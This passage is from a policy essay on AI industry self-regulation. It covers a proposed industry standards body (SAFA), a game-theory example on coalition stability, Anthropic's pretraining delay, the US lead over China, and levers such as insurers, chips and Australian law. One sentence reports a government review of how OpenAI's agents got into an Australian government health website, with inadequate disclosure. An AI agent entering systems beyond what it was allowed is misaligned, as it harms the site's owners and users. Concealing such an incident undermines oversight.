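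Successful self-regulation can also weaken the threat of outside regulation. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* recommends self-regulation partly because it makes outside regulation less likely. Trout cites scholars who think INPO stays effective because of a permanent threat of stricter rules. The NRC may soon test their view, since its chairman has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the nuclear industry's strong safety culture.

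Inspection will also be hard to copy. INPO relies on engineers from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like. OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's engineers spend two weeks reading its training code. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected the same difficulty in oil drilling, where companies use more varied technology than nuclear utilities do and guard it from each other. Independent evaluators such as METR avoid this problem, but they have far fewer people with experience running a frontier laboratory.

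Some technical checks don't work without an outsider. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 methods of governing AI models while they are in use, under four kinds of regime. Self-regulation without an independent certifier was rated weakest, and it was the only regime that made any of the methods unworkable. Three methods need someone trusted to vouch for a company's evidence, which the company cannot usefully do itself. An accredited laboratory or auditor could remove that obstacle.

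The power to expel a member matters only if membership is worth keeping. A company that left the White House accord would lose some goodwill, while a utility that left INPO would have to satisfy its insurer. Trout's remedy is a law requiring the largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a company they own together. Each would then pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to inspect them. Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that sharing costs would lead to effective inspections. In 1975 Congress made reactor owners share the cost of any major accident, but they would pay only after one happened, and they did not set up an effective inspection body until after the Three Mile Island accident.

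## Can the willing companies go ahead without the others?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a safety body backed by the federal government. When that plan stalled, they began planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on their own. It would probably start without Meta, most open-weight developers and the Chinese companies. Three companies that want strict rules can agree on much more than a larger group that includes reluctant members, but competitors outside the group may keep developing AI at full speed.

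### What would SAFA do?

The three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff they could not rely on the US government to lead the effort.

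SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents and support the outside organisations that test models before release. Asianet Newsable reports that SAFA would also define how the companies' voluntary promises should work in practice and set qualifications for independent auditors.

The White House accord leaves both of those last questions open. It requires an outside auditor but lets each company decide who is qualified, and Altman's promise of "employee-like access" for evaluators turned out to mean less at OpenAI than at Anthropic. SAFA could define that access by listing what evaluators must be able to see and whom they may talk to. But SAFA may come too late for the first round, since the accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and SAFA might not exist until 2027.

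The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly, and ETV Bharat reports similar doubts in the industry about its technical expertise. SAFA could probably pay better and hire faster. But CAISI doesn't depend on funding from the companies it tests, and as a government office it can more easily consult intelligence agencies about classified threats. A sensible division would leave the tests that involve state secrets to CAISI and give SAFA the routine ones.

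The candidates for SAFA's leadership have political influence. Besides the former White House advisers Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, the group considered Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as chair. The possible scientific advisers know the field but have awkward ties to it. Beth Barnes runs METR, which evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI and would have to meet whatever qualifications SAFA set. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to 李, the group had not yet formally approached some of the people on its lists.

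SAFA's membership and powers are also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models reached its threshold. SAFA would set that threshold, but it could not force a company that had never joined to submit a model. Stan noted in late September that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

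A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety non-profit, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry. All three companies already belong to the Forum, so SAFA will be worth having only if it does something the Forum doesn't, such as refusing to recognise a weak auditor or announcing that a member has broken a promise.

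A news aggregator reported that SAFA had launched in October, but by early December 2026 none of the three companies appeared to have confirmed the launch or announced SAFA's chief executive or members.

### A small strict group or a large loose one?

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied a similar choice, asking which environmental treaties would survive if no authority could force countries to join or stay. He found that a treaty could keep many members only when cooperation gained them little. If the potential gains were large, only a few countries would stay in.

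An example with invented numbers shows why. Six developers are considering a precaution that would cost each of them $100 million a year. Each company that takes it prevents accidents that would have cost all six $40 million each, through effects such as lost customers and stricter laws.

| Companies taking the precaution | Yearly gain to each of them | Yearly gain to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
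| 1 | –$60 million | $40 million |
| 2 | –$20 million | $80 million |
| 3 | $20 million | $120 million |
| 4 | $60 million | $160 million |
| 5 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 6 | $140 million | – |

A group of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would lose money and stop, so the company that left would give up its $20 million gain. But a fourth company has no reason to join, because it gains $120 million a year by staying out and would gain only $60 million as a member. Together, the six companies gain $420 million, half of what they would gain if all of them took the precaution.

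If accidents are worse, and each company's precaution saves every company $60 million instead of $40 million, two companies are enough to make the precaution worth its cost, so the stable group shrinks to two. The total gain is $520 million, a third of the $1.56 billion that all six could achieve.

Barrett later found, in *Consensus Treaties* (2002), that countries can sometimes do better with a treaty that requires less of each country but that all of them join. In the first version of the example, an agreement among all six companies would have to require at least half of the precaution to do as well as three companies taking all of it. The White House accord is unlikely to meet that threshold, because it required almost nothing new of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the earlier five-company example, three strict companies also did better than a weak standard for everyone.

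AI developers differ from the countries in Barrett's model in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. Those countries care only about their own costs and benefits, while some AI executives will spend money on safety because they believe in it. But a developer that stays out of an agreement might win a market by doing so, while a country that stays out of a pollution treaty usually doesn't.

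### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns most of its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Although no accident had forced the delay, Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment before it continued, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

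UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the delay to move dozens of engineers from improving the models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters to make the models harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, so the delay will set Anthropic's progress back by somewhat less than six weeks.

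Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It no longer lets a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on future models for the first 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

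Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of restraint than Meta's delay of its Muse agent, because it affects the development of Anthropic's main model. It also goes well beyond what Anthropic's own safety policy requires when its rivals are close behind. A sceptic could reply that six weeks isn't long, and that Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to affect the price it got for them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

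In early December, Anthropic was the only one of SAFA's three founders visibly slowing down, though all three may well agree on tests and auditors. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, but those limits concern future systems. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the development Amodei most wants to slow.

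### What do outsiders gain when members slow down?

A competitor gains time to catch up. Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October, and independent testers disagreed about how close the company had come to catching up. Vals ranked the model first on cybersecurity, but Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests in one index, gave it 44 points. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four weeks later, scored 65.

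Artificial Analysis did not test the stronger Muse Wonder Full for that score, so 21 points probably overstates the gap. No one can reliably convert the points into months, either. Still, the two results together suggest that Meta was well behind in general but level or ahead in one dangerous field. If SAFA's planners left Meta out of the first round because its models seemed too weak, they should probably reconsider.

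Meta must have trained Muse Wonder mostly before Amodei's September essay, and Anthropic's delay came later, so the model isn't evidence that Meta benefited from anyone's restraint. How much Meta could gain from now on depends on how far behind it is. If it is three months behind the members of SAFA and they slow to half their usual speed, it will catch up in six months and could then set the pace.

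Meta could also win customers while Anthropic holds back releases, though many would probably go to Google or OpenAI first. Some researchers may prefer to work where they can build faster. Amodei's "race to the top" should counteract this. He says in his November essay that it works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead, so Anthropic would keep some influence if it fell behind.

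Companies that are behind learn from the leaders' products, so a slowdown in which the leaders release fewer products also gives outsiders less to learn from. This matters most in the case of China.

### How much delay does the lead over China allow?

In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. If they slow by more, he wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

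Suppose American companies have an eight-month lead, meaning that Chinese developers will reach today's American level eight months from now. If the American companies slow to half speed and the Chinese do not slow at all, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 16 months. At three-quarters speed, it lasts 32 months. In both cases, by the time the lead is gone, the American companies are eight months behind where they would have been at full speed.

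The willing companies would not want to give up their whole lead. If they decided to keep three months of it, they would have five months to give up. They could stop completely for five months, run at half speed for 10, or run at three-quarters speed for 20.

Anthropic's six-week postponement would take about 1.4 of those five months if every American developer copied it. Amodei's proposed waiting period could take more. If each new generation of models were delayed by the full wait, two generations would take four months with a 60-day wait and six with a 90-day wait, which is more than the five available. The actual time lost should be less, since engineers can do other useful work during the wait.

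The plan goes wrong if the lead is smaller than the planners think. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind, so assuming a lead of eight months is a little optimistic. The table shows what happens to two plans, one that uses five months of the lead and one that uses seven.

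| Actual lead at the start | After five months of delay | After seven months of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| 8 months | 3 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| 6.5 months | 1.5 months ahead | Half a month behind |
| 4 months | 1 month behind | 3 months behind |

The cautious plan still works if the estimate of the lead is off by three months, while the bolder plan allows for an error of only one month. American companies could reduce the danger by delaying in short steps and measuring the lead again each time.

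#### Does China slow down too?

The calculation so far assumes that Chinese developers carry on regardless. ChinaTalk argues that they wouldn't, and compares them to cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save energy. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American labs have already shown to work, and can buy similar training data more cheaply once someone else has proved its value. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

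The time available for delay would stay at six or seven months if American restraint took away none of that help, and could eventually double if it took away all of it. How much it takes away depends on what the American companies hold back. If they keep building models but wait longer to release them, Chinese developers lose access to new models for about as long as the wait, so the real gap may hardly change and could even widen. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research do reduce the lead. But each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less progress than one might expect.

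ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China. In *America First*, mtslive suggests something similar about open models from abroad, but acknowledges that this is speculation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also says it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan put an international agreement first.

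These arguments seem right about release delays, but they depend heavily on an estimate of how much China gains by following. Chinese developers might also respond to a slowdown by doing more original research, since there would be less to copy.

#### What counts as a lead?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead refers to, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. A single figure for the lead can mislead. If a Chinese developer were eight months behind on average but only two months behind in hacking, a plan based on the average would give up the lead in hacking first.

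Holding back releases makes it harder to measure the gap between American and Chinese models, because outsiders can compare only the models they can use. If Anthropic keeps its best model internal for six months and Moonshot publishes a new one, the gap will appear to close even if nothing has changed inside Anthropic. Politicians may then demand an end to the slowdown. CAISI or an embedded evaluator could avoid this by testing unreleased American models against the newest Chinese ones.

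The members of SAFA may be limited more by their lead over other American companies than by the lead over China. If American companies are only a few months apart, Meta or SpaceXAI could overtake the members long before a Chinese company does. That would not raise Amodei's worry about authoritarian governments, but it would end the members' control over the pace. A law that bound every American developer would let them use the full lead over China.

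### What have Chinese developers promised?

No leading Chinese developer appears to have promised to slow down. By mid-2026 Zhipu AI still had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, and none of the 12 policies that METR counted came from a Chinese company.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments arranged by a domestic industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about what the models can do. The commitments are similar in scope to those American companies made in 2023, and similarly vague.

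Moonshot took a more concrete step when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That is a sacrifice for a company competing on capability, and removing the knowledge suits an open-weight model, whose users can strip out other safeguards. But the previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking than anything Moonshot had offered before.

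In September, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having the same kind of change of heart as the American executives. That was less true by November, at least of the authorities. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that month warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay does not commit Moonshot or DeepSeek to anything, but the government can order Chinese developers to slow down, so the party's opinion may matter more than the developers' own.

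### Two rivals and the cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated on one narrow danger in early December. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets, and both companies had told the government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency asked them to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

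On 3 December, White House officials and the accord's six signatories repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA. Two days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

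This was easier than an agreement on pace because only two companies had to agree, and neither wants to be the one whose model breaks online banking. Keeping an attack secret also loses them very little business. Each could take its precautions whether or not the other did, and competition law was unlikely to be an obstacle because the subject was so technical.

Even here, the two companies can't protect the public alone. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If competitors are eight months behind, the secret may be safe for about eight months. That helps if engineers can fix the weakness by then, but replacing widely used encryption usually takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI would do better to share what defenders need with Google, Meta and other large technology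 companies soon, while keeping the details of the attack to themselves.

Their statement is therefore an encouraging precedent for sharing warnings and guarding dangerous knowledge, but it offers little evidence about whether the two companies could agree to delay a profitable model.

### How could the members draw in the others?

#### Conditional promises

The leading companies' safety policies already let them relax or skip some precautions if their rivals are careless. A reluctant company can exploit this condition by refusing to cooperate. The members of SAFA could instead promise a minimum regardless of what others do, and offer more if others join. For example, they might wait 30 days before using a new model for research, and 90 days if Meta and SpaceXAI agreed to do the same. If Meta refused, it would lose the benefit of its rivals waiting another 60 days, but they would still wait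 the first 30.

This would appeal to a company that fears being left behind by self-improving AI, but not to one that expects to win the race. It might not be enough for a company that needs to move faster than the leaders to catch up.

#### Customers, insurers and government buyers

Buyers can put pressure on a company without any agreement among its competitors. A bank that uses AI agents could refuse to buy from a developer without a qualified auditor. The bank would struggle to define "qualified" now, but SAFA's plan to set qualifications could help a good deal. The pressure would work best on companies that sell to other businesses, so it would affect Meta less.

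Insurers could give certified companies a discount. A company that paid $500 million a year for insurance and got 20% off would save $100 million, the full yearly cost of the precaution in the earlier example. But Meta and Google are rich enough to carry most risks themselves, so they would not need the insurance unless a law or a large customer required it.

Governments buy AI too, and OpenAI's June blueprint proposed attaching conditions to those purchases. This might influence SpaceXAI more than Meta, because xAI won a Pentagon contract in 2025, while Meta's advertising income far exceeds anything it could earn from federal agencies. Federal conditions would need White House support, and an administration that won't require tests by law may not require them in its contracts either, although a state or a foreign government could.

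#### Suppliers of computing power

A developer cannot train a frontier model without chips, so suppliers have more power over a reluctant company than anyone else does, but they are unlikely to use it voluntarily. Nvidia opposes a common regulator and profits when everyone builds faster. If Google and its partners agreed to refuse computing power to an outsider, that could be an illegal boycott.

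Governments can use this power lawfully, and the United States already does so against China. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Since 19 November, the US has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected a complete loss of that access to double the time between its major releases, to a year or more. A slower Moonshot would give American companies more room to slow down too. But chip controls don't make Chinese developers more careful, and they may make Beijing less willing to discuss a joint limit.

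#### Law

Amodei thinks only a law can ensure that most companies comply. Australia may provide an early test of this. On 10 November, its government announced that it would legislate safety duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). Companies would have to secure their models throughout development, publish a safety framework, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The same day, the government released a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website, and called the company's disclosure inadequate.

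Meta would have to comply with the law or keep its frontier models out of Australia, whatever it thought of SAFA. Australia is a small market, so a company could afford to leave it. But a company that had let evaluators in to satisfy Australia would find it harder to argue that doing so is impractical in the United States. The Australian government has not yet decided which models the law will cover or when it will start.

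Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's proposal for a speed limit doesn't specify who would control the regulator. He also expects the largest companies to use their many lawyers to write the rules and shut out everyone else. His first objection is a good reason to give companies a right of appeal and to limit the regulator to a few severe dangers, as Amodei suggested in June. The second is harder to answer if legislators take their technical rules from SAFA, as they may well do because they have few experts of their own. Meta and the open-weight developers would then have to obey standards that three competitors had written. That prospect might persuade them to join SAFA early, while they could still influence the standards, but only if SAFA gave new members a real vote.
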